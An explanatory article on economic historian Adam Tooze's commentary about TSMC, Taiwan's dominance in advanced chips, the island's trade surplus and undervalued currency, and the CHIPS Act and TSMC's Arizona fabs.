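# Adam Tooze on Taiwan, TSMC and the geopolitics of chip supply

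## Who is Adam Tooze, and how did the world come to depend on chips from Taiwan?

Adam Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University. He became known for his books on economic crises, and since about 2023 he has also commented on semiconductor chips, the small pieces of silicon that run phones, cars, weapons and AI systems. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the newest chips and is based in Taiwan, which China claims. Tooze has not written a book on the subject. His views appear in newsletters, interviews and podcasts, and some are only one line long.

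Tooze grew up in West Germany and studied economics before he turned to history. As late as 2015 he was, in his own phrase, "a secret name that grad students knew about". The journalist Robert Baird (2026), in *The crisis whisperer*, dates his wider recognition to 2018 and *Crashed*, Tooze's history of the 2008 financial crisis, which treats the world economy as a web of company balance sheets and pays less attention to trade between nations. *Shutdown* (2021) covered the economic shock of the pandemic. Tooze now writes for the *Financial Times* and the *London Review of Books*, and he co-hosts the podcast *Ones and Tooze*. His daily newsletter, Chartbook, has more than 160,000 subscribers and earns him more than his professorship does.

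Tooze's interest in China came late. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica Podcast on Chinese affairs, introduced him in the summer of 2024 by saying that Tooze "will modestly insist that he's not a China specialist". He writes about the country because, as he told Baird, working on *Crashed* convinced him that it would overtake the United States as the dominant economic power. He also considers China's rise unprecedented and thinks old categories will not explain it. He was taking Chinese lessons three times a week when the profile appeared.

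In *Chip wars, deglobalization, a maverick economist & Russia reorienting* (October 2023), Tooze described semiconductors, a focus of Chartbook, as an "emerging field of geopolitical anxiety and contest, with America playing aggressive defense". He gave a military reason for the contest: AI systems that run on advanced chips matter for surveillance, supercomputers and hypersonic missiles, so Washington was trying to stop China from buying the technology or developing its own.

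That remark comes from an issue of Top Links, Chartbook's regular digest, where readers can easily mistake other people's words for Tooze's. An item typically has a heading, a few sentences by Tooze, and then a longer passage by somebody else with the source given underneath. In the October 2023 item, Tooze's own words end at a colon, and the paragraphs that follow, about loopholes in the American rules, are Bloomberg's. In the same issue, a comment on the Gaza war by Gregg Carlstrom comes before Tooze's note on it. Tooze's full essays also quote at length. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* wrote the words "flailing has-been", about the American chipmaker Intel, which appear in a Tooze essay of August 2024. When Tooze reprints a passage without comment, readers can infer only that he thinks it worth reading.

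### How chipmaking came to Taiwan

For the industry's first decades, chip companies mostly designed and made their own chips. Intel and Texas Instruments sold the chips they made in their factories, called fabs, while IBM and AT&T made chips for their own machines. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, describe how TSMC broke this pattern in 1987 as the first foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese government put $100 million toward the first plant, and the Dutch company Philips was among the early customers.

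The state had been working to develop a chip industry since the 1970s. Its officials judged that Taiwan lacked the capital and skill to compete with American and Japanese companies across the whole industry, so they concentrated on precision manufacturing. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, describes how a government research institute licensed production technology from the American company RCA and trained a generation of engineers on it. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent decades at Texas Instruments. He made the important decision that TSMC would sell no chips of its own, so designers could share their plans without helping a competitor. After 1995, a world trade agreement on patents and trade secrets made this arrangement even safer.

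Companies could now sell chips without owning a fab. These "fabless" companies, which include Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple, spend their money on research, while foundries spend theirs on buildings and machines. By 2020, four of the ten largest semiconductor companies by revenue were fabless. Bown and Wang doubt that such companies would exist without contract manufacturers.

So much of the work goes to one foundry partly because fabs are so expensive. A leading-edge fab, one that uses the newest manufacturing processes, costs more than $20 billion to build and equip, and the owner pays nearly all of that whether the fab runs full or half empty. Few chip designers could fill one alone, but a foundry can pool orders from dozens of them and use the revenue to help pay for the next generation of machines. In 2021, TSMC announced that it would spend $100 billion on new capacity over three years.

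The other part is skill. Every batch of silicon contains some faulty chips, and engineers learn to reduce the share of failures mostly by making more chips. Bown and Wang cite an older study of memory chips, covering 1974 to 1992, in which the cost of each chip fell by 20 per cent every time a producer's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a company with ten times its rival's cumulative output has been through about 3.3 more doublings, so its cost per chip is a little under half its rival's (0.8 to the power of 3.3). TSMC makes processors rather than memory chips, so the exact rate may not carry over, but the company with the most orders still learns fastest, which brings it more orders.

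Subsidies also helped. The American industry's trade association estimated in 2020 that running a fab in the United States cost 30 per cent more than in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40 to 70 per cent of its estimated cost gaps with Asian locations to foreign government support. The association's members stood to gain from American subsidies, so its estimates warrant some caution. But the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity clearly fell, from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020.

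Tooze came to the subject through Intel, one of the industry's losers. Intel is the focus of his fullest Chartbook essay on chipmaking, *Chartbook 306 Nodes, rebar and private equity*, which mentions TSMC only in passing. He wrote it in August 2024, just after Intel had announced 15,000 job cuts and suspended its dividend. In it he recalled going on German television a year earlier to question Berlin's planned subsidy for an Intel plant, and he gave three reasons for his doubts. First, private companies in this industry invest more than $10 billion a quarter, a pace few governments can match. Second, the market swings between shortage and glut faster than governments can act, and the politicians of 2023 were still responding to the post-pandemic shortage while the industry was sliding into a surplus. Third, industrial policy, meaning government action to build up a chosen industry, works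 best early on or where many firms compete, but chipmaking by then was "a vast oligopoly in which the winning and losing hands were already distributed".

Taiwan's history supports the point about timing. In 1987 the government's $100 million helped Taiwan enter a business that nobody else was in. China has tried to enter it much later. Its main state chip fund has raised tens of billions of dollars since 2014, yet in 2024 Bown and Wang still placed SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, several years behind TSMC, partly because the industry favours incumbents and partly because of American export controls.

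Tooze compares chips to a farm commodity whose price regularly booms and busts. The comparison fits memory chips better than it fits TSMC, because Samsung's and Micron's memory chips are largely interchangeable and some of the output trades on a spot market. Customers who want TSMC's newest process can't buy it on a spot market.

### What the "90 per cent" figure counts

In April 2026 Klingler-Vidra put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, an interview from the same year, gives the share as roughly 90 per cent, and as 99 per cent for the chips used to train the most capable AI models.

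The figure depends on which chips count as "most advanced", which Klingler-Vidra does not specify. Bown and Wang cite an older figure with a clear definition, from a 2021 study that gave TSMC 92 per cent and Samsung 8 per cent of world production at "nodes" below ten nanometres. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.

The figure is a share of only the top of the market. It excludes the older chips used in cars and washing machines, whose shortage in 2021 stopped car plants in the United States and Germany. It also excludes memory chips, which made up about 23 per cent of industry sales in 2022. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold nearly all of the main memory segment.

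The 2021 definition is also out of date. TSMC now produces at two nanometres, so "below ten" covers several generations, some of them no longer new. The original split gave Intel no share, but Intel has since begun volume production in Ireland with the most advanced type of equipment. The 90 per cent is TSMC's share, which no longer quite matches Taiwan's because TSMC has opened a fab in Arizona. These changes don't make the concentration much less extreme, but the figure covers only chips below ten nanometres, so it is badly wrong to repeat it as "90 per cent of the world's chips".

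Taiwan also depends on other countries. Only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Most of the other important equipment comes from Tokyo Electron in Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Two more American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, share the market for chip-design software with Siemens of Germany. The American companies Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple design much of what TSMC makes. *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026) quotes an analyst who concludes that this position, with the rest of the supply chain in allied countries, gives Washington "enormous control over chips". A foreign government could do great harm to Taiwan's fabs by cutting off machines, spare parts or software.

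### Chips and oil

By 2026 Tooze was treating chips as a force in the whole world economy. In *Chartbook 442*, an April essay on trade imbalances, Tooze (2026) listed the AI boom as one of four "truly radical forces" of the mid-2020s, along with Trump's trade policy, American budget deficits and China's turn to industrial policy. He wrote that demand from data centres had grown large enough to shift global trade patterns, most visibly in Taiwan and South Korea, and he thought people were neglecting their export boom.

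Tooze (2026) followed with a shorter remark on 19 November in *Top Links 1290 Chips overtake oil and gas*, noting with an exclamation mark that world trade in chips had passed trade in oil and gas. The claim is most likely based on a Deutsche Bank analysis of data from the International Trade Centre. This is an inference, as the claim was already circulating, and Daily Chartbook, an unrelated newsletter, had run it three days earlier under the headline *Global trade in semiconductors now exceeds trade in oil and gas* (2026).

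*美元升值背后* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailianshe), gives the bank's figures as rolling four-quarter totals of export value. In the twelve months to the end of March 2026, chip exports came to about $1.61 trillion and oil and gas exports to about $1.53 trillion, the first time chip exports had been larger. A quarter later, the totals were $1.60 trillion for chips and $1.47 trillion for oil and gas.

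The gap grew from about $80 billion to $130 billion, even though chip exports fell slightly, because oil and gas exports dropped. War with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, cutting the flow of crude from 21.6 million barrels a day in late 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. Chips had already caught up with oil and gas because of AI demand, but part of their lead is due to the blocked strait and may shrink when the tankers return.

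The measure also covers chips of every kind from every country, so it does not measure TSMC directly. And because it adds up gross exports, it can count some of the same value twice: a foundry finishes the silicon wafer in one country, and another company often cuts, tests and packages it in a second. Oil can be resold across borders too, but it does not normally pass through this kind of production chain.

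Oil exporters used to put much of their surplus into American government bonds, which helped to finance Washington's deficits. Based on the numbers, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank expects more of the money from Asia's chip exporters to flow into technology shares, start-ups and data centres, because these exporters have closer ties to American technology companies. He expects bigger swings in asset prices as a result. Reid calls this the "chip dollar", and neither the phrase nor the argument comes from Tooze.

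Export value alone doesn't show whether chips have taken over oil's role. *Is Chips the New Oil?* (Ke, 2026) lists four features of that role: nobody could replace oil in the short run, governments could withhold it, it had its own pricing system, and a shock to its supply raised prices and cut growth in every importing country at once. Advanced chips plainly share the first two features but fall short on the third, which makes them a more awkward dependency than oil. A refinery that loses a cargo of crude can bid for another at a published price, but Nvidia has nowhere to place an equivalent order if TSMC's fabs stop.

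## What does Tooze say the chip boom does to Taiwan's own economy?

The AI boom has brought Taiwan enormous export income. Tooze has treated that income as a possible problem for the island as well as a windfall, but there is little on record from him about it. On 22 May 2026, he and Cameron Abadi, the *Foreign Policy* editor who co-hosts his podcast *Ones and Tooze*, released a 49-minute episode called "Taiwan". They discuss the island's huge trade surplus, which they trace partly to chipmaking, and how it affects Taiwan. The episode's published description lists these topics but doesn't give Tooze's conclusions.

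Tooze (2026) gave one item the heading "Unhappy Taiwan" in *Top Links 1202 Bond market denialism* on 23 August. The heading suggests that he doesn't see the boom as purely good for Taiwan, but two words are weak evidence, and most of the writing in that series is by other people.

Tooze's general view of surpluses is easier to establish. In *Chartbook 442*, he explains that economists watch the gap between exports and imports because exports add to demand at home, while imports shift demand to foreign producers. By that reasoning Taiwan should be thriving, and its economy is growing very fast. The economists Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Chang-Tai Hsieh of the University of Chicago give the fullest accounts of how such a surplus can still hurt the people who earn it, but their views are not necessarily Tooze's.

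### Where the dollars go

Taiwan's exports reached a record $640 billion in 2025, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026). Chatterjee's *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (2026) puts them at $574.3 billion for January to August 2026, up 44.2 per cent from a year earlier and already about 90 per cent of the 2025 total. In a May 2026 talk reported in Stanford REAP's *The Ghost of Plaza*, Hsieh put the surplus at 20 per cent of GDP for 2025 and projected perhaps 35 per cent for 2026. The surplus has kept growing since then, and Song (2026), in *Taiwan's trade surplus hits record high as tech boom continues*, reported a new record in September.

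AmCham Taiwan puts output per head at $38,000 to $40,000. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so its economy is roughly $900 billion, and a surplus of 20 per cent of GDP is about $180 billion a year, or nearly $8,000 per resident. By comparison, China's $1.2 trillion surplus, which Tooze discussed with Kuo in *China Shock 2.0* in June 2026, is about 6 per cent of its GDP.

TSMC's customers pay mostly in American dollars, but the company pays its engineers, builders and taxes in Taiwan dollars, so it has to sell some of the American dollars it earns. When all exporters do this, the Taiwan dollar should rise, making Taiwanese goods more expensive abroad and foreign goods cheaper at home, and gradually shrinking the trade surplus. In Taiwan, however, other institutions have kept buying the American dollars. For years the main buyer was the central bank, which added them to its reserves. After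 about 2010, regulators let life insurers hold more of their assets abroad, and the insurers took over much of the buying.

The insurers have plenty of money to invest because Taiwan saves about 35 per cent of GDP, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to a limited safety net, cautious government budgets and an ageing population. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that the local bond market is small and that American interest rates have been consistently higher than Taiwanese ones. By the end of March 2025 the insurers held $778 billion of foreign assets, more than four-fifths of a year's GDP. Over 90 per cent was in American dollars, most of it in US corporate debt. Their purchases of foreign assets reduce the central bank's need to hold the currency down itself.

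The Taiwan dollar has therefore not strengthened as a surplus country's currency normally would. According to *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the Évian summit, the currencies of Asia's big surplus economies weakened against the US dollar over five years in which their surpluses soared.

### What a stronger currency would cost

The insurers collect premiums and owe their policyholders in Taiwan dollars, but much of what they own is in American dollars. Suppose an insurer holds $1 billion of American bonds when one American dollar buys 32 Taiwan dollars (NT$32). The bonds are worth NT$32 billion. The insurer has promised its policyholders NT$30 billion, which leaves NT$2 billion of capital. If the Taiwan dollar strengthens until an American dollar buys only NT$29, the bonds are worth NT$29 billion. The insurer has lost NT$3 billion, even though no borrower has defaulted, and it can no longer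 cover its promises.

The insurer in the example could have protected itself with a hedge, a contract that fixes the exchange rate in advance. Insurance Business' *Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission summons insurers over currency surge* reported a Bank of America estimate that Taiwan's life insurers had hedged about 65 per cent of their foreign holdings at the end of 2024. At that ratio, the insurer would lose NT$1.05 billion and keep about half its capital. Across the whole industry, roughly $245 billion of US dollar assets would be unhedged, and a 10 per cent fall in the US dollar would cost the insurers about $25 billion.

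Hedging everything would be expensive for the insurers, because a hedge costs roughly the difference between American and Taiwanese interest rates. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Impediment to Balance of Payments Adjustment*, Setser argues that if the insurers hedged most of their bonds, the remaining yield would not cover the payouts they had promised. If they don't hedge, a stronger Taiwan dollar reduces their capital. They would therefore prefer the central bank to stop the currency from rising.

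In May 2025 the Taiwan dollar had its biggest one-day gain in more than thirty years. The financial regulator called the largest insurers to urgent meetings. According to Setser, the central bank blocked a further rise, adding $10 billion to its reserves that month.

The regulator has also adopted new accounting rules, arguing that short-term currency swings distort insurers' earnings and that most of the resulting gains and losses are unrealised. Setser, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2026, objected that there is no theoretical reason for the exchange rate to return to its level when an insurer bought a bond. He considers the Taiwan dollar undervalued on nearly every measure. If he is right, a rise in the currency could well be permanent, which would make the losses permanent too. As long as insurers keep putting the surplus into unhedged foreign bonds, a later rise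 will cost them more.

### Who gains and who pays

The weak currency makes imports more expensive for households. Fuel priced at $100 costs a Taiwanese buyer NT$3,200 at an exchange rate of 32 to the dollar, but would cost NT$2,500 at 25. An engineer who shares in TSMC's profits can afford the difference more easily than a shop assistant.

Taiwan's economy grew 8.7 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence's *How TSMC Powered Taiwan's Remarkable GDP Growth*. In July 2026 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's foremost research institution, forecast growth of 10.16 per cent for the year, up from the 3.71 per cent it had forecast in December. The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026) contrasted this growth with the experience of people outside the chip industry. It was one of several reports on that theme that summer, and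 appeared a week before Tooze's "Unhappy Taiwan".

Taiwan's consumer confidence index fell to 62.08 in May, its lowest since January 2023 and far below the 100 that marks optimism, according to Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), which was relaying the South Korean newspaper *Hankyoreh*. The agency has ties to Chinese state media, and Beijing has an interest in stories of Taiwanese discontent, but other reports describe the same split. Monocle puts the average monthly salary at about NT$47,750 (around $1,500) and describes wages as flat. CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron's Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan's AI Wage Gap Has Become* (2026) finds that semiconductor workers earn far above the national average, though even they are in dispute with employers over their share of the profits. Shareholders have also done well, and TSMC alone makes up more than 44 per cent of Taiwan's main stock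 index.

The exchange rate explains only part of this. *Hankyoreh* also blames high house prices and high inflation. A stronger currency would do little to lower house prices directly, and the claim of high inflation is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg Intelligence's description of inflation as relatively low. A weak currency can keep imports expensive for years without making their prices rise. That would fit the complaint about living costs, but it would not show that inflation has eroded people's pay.

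Household spending in Taiwan is also far weaker than in other developed economies, according to TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese site summarising an article in *The Economist*, and population ageing has not raised it. Hsieh attributes this partly to a cultural norm of sacrifice among Taiwanese workers, which a constant sense of economic insecurity helps to justify. On his account, low pay and low spending helped to build the surplus, but workers have gained little from it.

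### Dutch disease and "Taiwanese disease"

In 2023, Tooze circulated a text that offers another diagnosis. Dyrehaugen's *Taiwan*, an online collection of reading notes, files it under Tooze's name with the title "Taiwan's microchip dominance is risking Dutch disease". A newspaper reporter almost certainly wrote it, since it quotes an engineer and describes the presidential campaign of Ko Wen-je, the former mayor of Taipei. The source is probably the *Financial Times*, because the text abbreviates 4.8 million as "4.8mn" in that paper's style, though the style alone doesn't prove it.

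Dutch disease is named after the Netherlands, where gas exports in the 1960s and 1970s pushed up the guilder and made other Dutch goods harder to sell abroad. A booming industry can also harm other industries by drawing away workers and investment. Ko complained mainly about this second effect. He pointed to a widening gap in investment and incomes between technology and the rest of the economy, and campaigned on "five shortages": power, water, land, workers and jobs for highly qualified professionals.

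To support the case, the reporter noted that semiconductors had supplied almost 42 per cent of exports over the previous two years, up from about 33 per cent in 2016. The chip industry employed 663,000 people, while services employed 4.8 million and were languishing. But the reporter attributed the weakness of services to people spending less during the pandemic, which has nothing to do with chips.

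The chip industry's share of jobs also depends on how the industry is defined. The reporter calls 4.8 million a majority of jobs, which implies a total of at most 9.6 million and a chip share of at least 7 per cent. *Hankyoreh* puts the share at 2.8 per cent. On either count, more than nine in ten workers are outside the industry.

One reply to the Dutch disease argument is that chip exports leave a smaller share of each sale in the country than gas exports do. Once a gas field is running, most of the money from each sale stays in the country as profit, wages or tax, but a chipmaker has to spend much of its revenue on foreign machines, materials and software. Taiwanese companies that build computers around the chips also have to spend much of their revenue on imports. By Chatterjee's figures, data-processing machines, which include AI servers, made up 33.5 per cent of Taiwan's exports in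 the first eight months of 2026. If a company spends $60 on imported parts for a machine it sells for $100, only the remaining $40 can push up the Taiwan dollar.

The reply is a good reason to distrust the 42 per cent figure, which is a share of gross exports. It is a much weaker objection to the surplus, which is what remains after Taiwan has paid for its imports and, at 20 per cent of GDP, is still a huge inflow. The reply also doesn't address Ko's point about shortages. A gas field needs few workers once it is running, whereas fabs compete with other employers for engineers, electricity and water every day.

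A better objection is that Taiwan has kept its currency weak, whereas in the Dutch case the guilder rose and hurt other exporters. A weak currency should help Taiwan's makers of machine tools or bicycles sell abroad. In November 2025 *The Economist* used this weakness to make the opposite diagnosis, a "Taiwanese disease" of a badly undervalued currency and growing financial risks. In *The dollar depreciation society*, a podcast episode from the same month, the magazine called the Taiwan dollar perhaps the world's most undervalued currency, according to its Big Mac index, which compares the price of a hamburger in different countries. Monocle's estimate that the currency is 55 per cent too cheap probably comes from the same index.

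Taiwan's central bank rejected the diagnosis. It said that supply and demand set the exchange rate, that most currency trading is now financial and little of it is related to trade in goods, and that the price of one product can't show a currency's proper value. It added that *The Economist* itself had acknowledged the index's limits.

The bank is right about the hamburger, whose price depends heavily on local wages and rents. Its point about finance is less convincing. The life insurers' purchases are a large part of those financial flows, and regulators helped create them. The bank also bought heavily in May 2025, if Setser's figure is correct.

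Tooze also discussed currency manipulation with Kuo in June 2026, and Kuo's outline of the conversation includes the argument that Switzerland is "the real manipulator". The Swiss central bank, like Taiwan's, has bought foreign currency on a vast scale to hold its own currency down, so the argument might extend to Taiwan, but the outline doesn't mention Taiwan.

Letting the Taiwan dollar rise would make imports cheaper for households. It would also hurt the insurers and could make older manufacturers less competitive abroad, as happened to Dutch manufacturers. TSMC could probably cope, since its customers have few alternatives, but a bicycle maker with competitors in Vietnam might not. TechNews describes Taiwan's traditional industries as already in decline, so the weak currency has not fully protected them.

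Hsieh also considers what would happen if the surplus went into factories that Taiwanese companies build abroad, including in the United States, instead of into foreign bonds. He thinks this might ease the political tension over trade. But the returns would go to the companies, and he sees no benefit for workers in Taiwan.

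## What does Tooze make of the CHIPS Act and TSMC's factories in Arizona?

TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, are the largest factories that Taiwanese companies are building in the United States, and the US government is helping to pay for them. Tooze doubts that American industrial policy can revive manufacturing and improve workers' lives as politicians have promised. He argues this most fully in a November 2024 *Financial Times* column, which covers industrial policy as a whole and mentions neither TSMC nor Arizona. Events in Phoenix since then are still a good test of his view.

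### What the government pays for

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, after the pandemic chip shortage. The American Prospect's *Chips on the Table* (2025) gives its budget as $52 billion, with $39 billion for manufacturing and $13 billion for research and development. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that by January 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 manufacturing projects, with about 59 per cent going to leading-edge processors. The department pays out the money as companies reach agreed milestones. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans.

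The Act also created a tax credit, which may matter more to TSMC than the grant. It originally covered 25 per cent of the cost of building and equipping a fab, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. On a $20 billion fab, the credit could be worth up to $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. To qualify, a company must start construction before 31 December 2026.

Intel won the largest grant, almost $7.9 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted its support for Intel into a shareholding, agreeing to release $8.9 billion in exchange for 9.9 per cent of the company. That sum included money from a separate defence programme. The deal freed Intel from the construction milestones in its original contract. It also lets the government buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. Intel's finance chief said this option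 was meant to deter the company from selling the business.

The deal does more to keep Intel's existing fabs in the company than to get new ones built. Intel has postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. This fits Tooze's 2024 argument that the industry's winners and losers were already settled, since paying for a fab's construction doesn't bring it customers. Intel's position has improved a little since then. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to work with Intel on AI products, and construction in Ohio was continuing in June 2026.

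### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 with a budget of $12 billion. Its planned investment is now 22 times as large.

| Date | Total pledged | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Second fab |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, packaging plants and a research centre |
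| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least four more fabs |

The White House gives a higher total. On 4 December 2026, Trump and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attended the groundbreaking for the fifth fab. Wei announced a $100 billion investment, and Trump added it to the existing $265 billion to get $365 billion. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), the company then explained that Wei meant the $100 billion from July, and that the total was still $265 billion. A White House official repeated the higher number anyway. TSMC's figure is safer to use because TSMC is making the investment.

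Most of the $265 billion is for fabs that don't make chips yet. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first fab is in volume production, which began in late 2024 using a four-nanometre process. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. AMD, which designs processors for computers and servers, has shipped millions of chips made in Arizona, according to Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026).

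TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025 but doesn't expect to make three-nanometre chips there in volume until the second half of 2027. It first has to install the machines and get the line to produce working chips consistently. The third fab should be making two-nanometre chips by the end of the decade, and TSMC has given no production date for the fifth. TSMC already makes two-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so Arizona's one working fab is about two generations behind.

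### Tooze's case against the industrial revival

Bloomberg's podcast *Odd Lots* released an interview, *Adam Tooze on the Big Misconceptions of the Chinese Economy*, on 12 September 2024. According to Bloomberg's summary, Tooze argues that the United States "may be making a mistake putting its chips down on an industrial revival". "Chips" here means gambling chips, and the summary is about manufacturing in general. He also rejects, according to the summary, the complaint that China floods the world with goods from too many factories, which had been one of the main justifications for American tariffs and subsidies.

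The summary gives Tooze's conclusions without his reasons, but he set out an argument about seven weeks later in *The old US economic policy is dying* (Tooze, 2024). He described a conflict between American industrial policy and the rest of American economic policy. Washington was subsidising factories to make more goods at home while running a large budget deficit, and the Federal Reserve was trying to keep employment high in an economy where 80 per cent of people work in services. The deficit and high employment create strong demand, which draws in imports whatever the government does for a few factories. He concluded that anyone serious about helping American workers would start with housing, health and childcare, and that "a chip fab here or there" would not materially change the country's social contract.

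Taiwan's export boom since then fits his point about demand, because American technology companies have been buying AI hardware much faster than the Arizona factories could make it.

In his 2023 essay *The storytelling of industrial policy in Europe and the United States*, Tooze called the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate and energy law, "symbolic politics" and calculated that it cost about 0.1 per cent of American GDP a year. By the same method, the CHIPS Act's $52 billion, spread over five years, is about $10 billion a year, or 0.05 per cent of the $20 trillion he used for GDP.

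GDP is a poor yardstick for a law aimed at a single industry, but the Act also looks modest compared with the industry's own spending. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026. At that rate, TSMC alone would spend as much as the Act's entire manufacturing fund in just over seven months. The main exception is the tax credit, which has no fixed budget and grows with the amount companies build. Tooze's phrase in the 2024 column, "a sprinkling of industrial subsidies", therefore understates what the government is offering.

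Tooze does not object to public investment as such. Baird recounts that in 2019 Tooze advised Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, to put a massive surge of investment ahead of worries about debt. He later complained that the Inflation Reduction Act was far smaller than its supporters first intended. Shortly before the 2024 election he called Biden's economic policy "Maga for thinking people", because he believed Biden, like Trump, was trying to preserve American dominance over China.

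Tooze made this argument to former Biden officials at a conference in Brussels in January 2025, ten days after Trump's second inauguration. Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, spoke proudly about the supply-chain papers her team had finished before leaving office. Tooze, joining by video, said the administration had "failed in its absolutely central mission" of preventing Trump's return, and that its members had hastened the collapse of the liberal world order they were mourning. Tai replied, "Where are your scars, Adam? I can show you mine." Tooze later admitted to Baird that the encounter was bruising, but he thought it confirmed his view that the Biden team were self-satisfied and had not understood that they had lost.

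The election is a poor test of the chip factories, though, because TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production only around the time of the vote, and the Department of Commerce signed its final award with TSMC ten days afterwards. The historian Brent Cebul explains more specifically why voters did not feel the benefits. He argues that Biden's programmes mainly subsidised corporations, and that the gains for workers were supposed to come later. His account supports Tooze's political criticism, but it does not settle whether the fabs are worth having for other reasons.

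### Jobs

The evidence supports Tooze on jobs. Wei expects the Phoenix site to create 18,000 jobs at TSMC, another 20,000 indirectly, and 40,000 in construction. The 38,000 lasting jobs would matter in Phoenix, but they would employ only about one in 4,000 of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. TSMC will have invested nearly $15 million for each person it employs there.

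Even the whole American chip industry would add few jobs. Its trade association has projected that 67,000 new positions, or 58 per cent of those it expects between 2023 and 2030, will go unfilled. That implies only about 115,000 new jobs, less than a tenth of one per cent of national employment. The projection also suggests that the industry has a greater shortage of trained people than of vacancies.

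In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, saying too few workers there could install the equipment. It planned to bring in specialists from Taiwan, and local construction unions objected. In December 2023 TSMC agreed to support a training programme, and the unions accepted some foreign workers. The fab started volume production in late 2024, ahead of the revised date.

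A defender of the Act could fairly reply that creating jobs was never its main purpose. Congress also wanted more chipmaking capacity, safer supply chains and a domestic source of chips for weapons. But Tooze was criticising the larger promise of an industrial revival for workers, which this reply doesn't defend.

### Cost

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and the best-known sceptic on cost, called the American effort to make more chips at home an "exercise in futility" in April 2022. He said that production cost 50 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan, compared with the trade association's figure of 30 per cent.

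Later evidence from Arizona is more encouraging. In September 2024, TSMC's trial production there reportedly achieved yields (the share of chips that work) similar to those of its established plants in Taiwan. This answered the worry that American fabs would produce too many faulty chips, at least for a process TSMC had already mastered at home. In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from Arizona cost AMD 5 to 20 per cent more than chips from Taiwan. Her figure is what a customer pays, so it doesn't show how much of the extra cost TSMC or the taxpayer absorbs.

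Buyers of expensive processors can accept a premium of that size. Suppose TSMC charges $100 to make a chip in Taiwan and $120 in Arizona, and the designer sells the finished processor for $1,000. The extra $20 is only 2 per cent of the selling price. A maker of cheap chips for washing machines would find a 20 per cent premium much harder to absorb.

Tooze wrote in the 2024 column that a large devaluation of the dollar would do more than subsidies to help American industry compete despite its high costs, though he admitted that nobody knew how to bring one about. He is probably right about industry as a whole, because a cheaper dollar helps every exporter. It would help chipmakers less, since fabs everywhere buy much of their equipment from the same few foreign companies.

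Suppose $40 of the $100 cost in Taiwan goes on local wages, power and construction, and the other $60 on imported machines and materials. If the Taiwan dollar rose by 25 per cent against the US dollar, the local costs would rise to $50 and the total to $110. The gap with Arizona would shrink from $20 to $10. This probably overstates the benefit, because a weaker US dollar would also raise the price of Dutch and Japanese machines in Arizona.

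### Did the subsidies bring TSMC to Arizona?

Defenders of the Act point to the private investment that followed it, nearly $400 billion across the industry by late 2024. Mike Schmidt, who ran the CHIPS programme office under Biden, called the Act "a critical catalyst" for TSMC's investment in March 2025. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, credited tariffs instead, according to CBS News. Trump had warned that TSMC would face a 25 per cent tariff on chips it made in Taiwan and sold in the United States.

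TSMC made its first pledge more than two years before the Act became law, so the Act can't be the whole explanation. Companies may have acted because they expected subsidies, and a 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that American chipmakers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. But TSMC's first pledge came a year before that. The Act more plausibly explains the third fab, which TSMC announced in April 2024 together with its preliminary grant. *Raising Arizona* (2025), an *Economist* article, reports that TSMC also promised then to make two-nanometre chips in Arizona, having previously kept its most advanced production in Taiwan.

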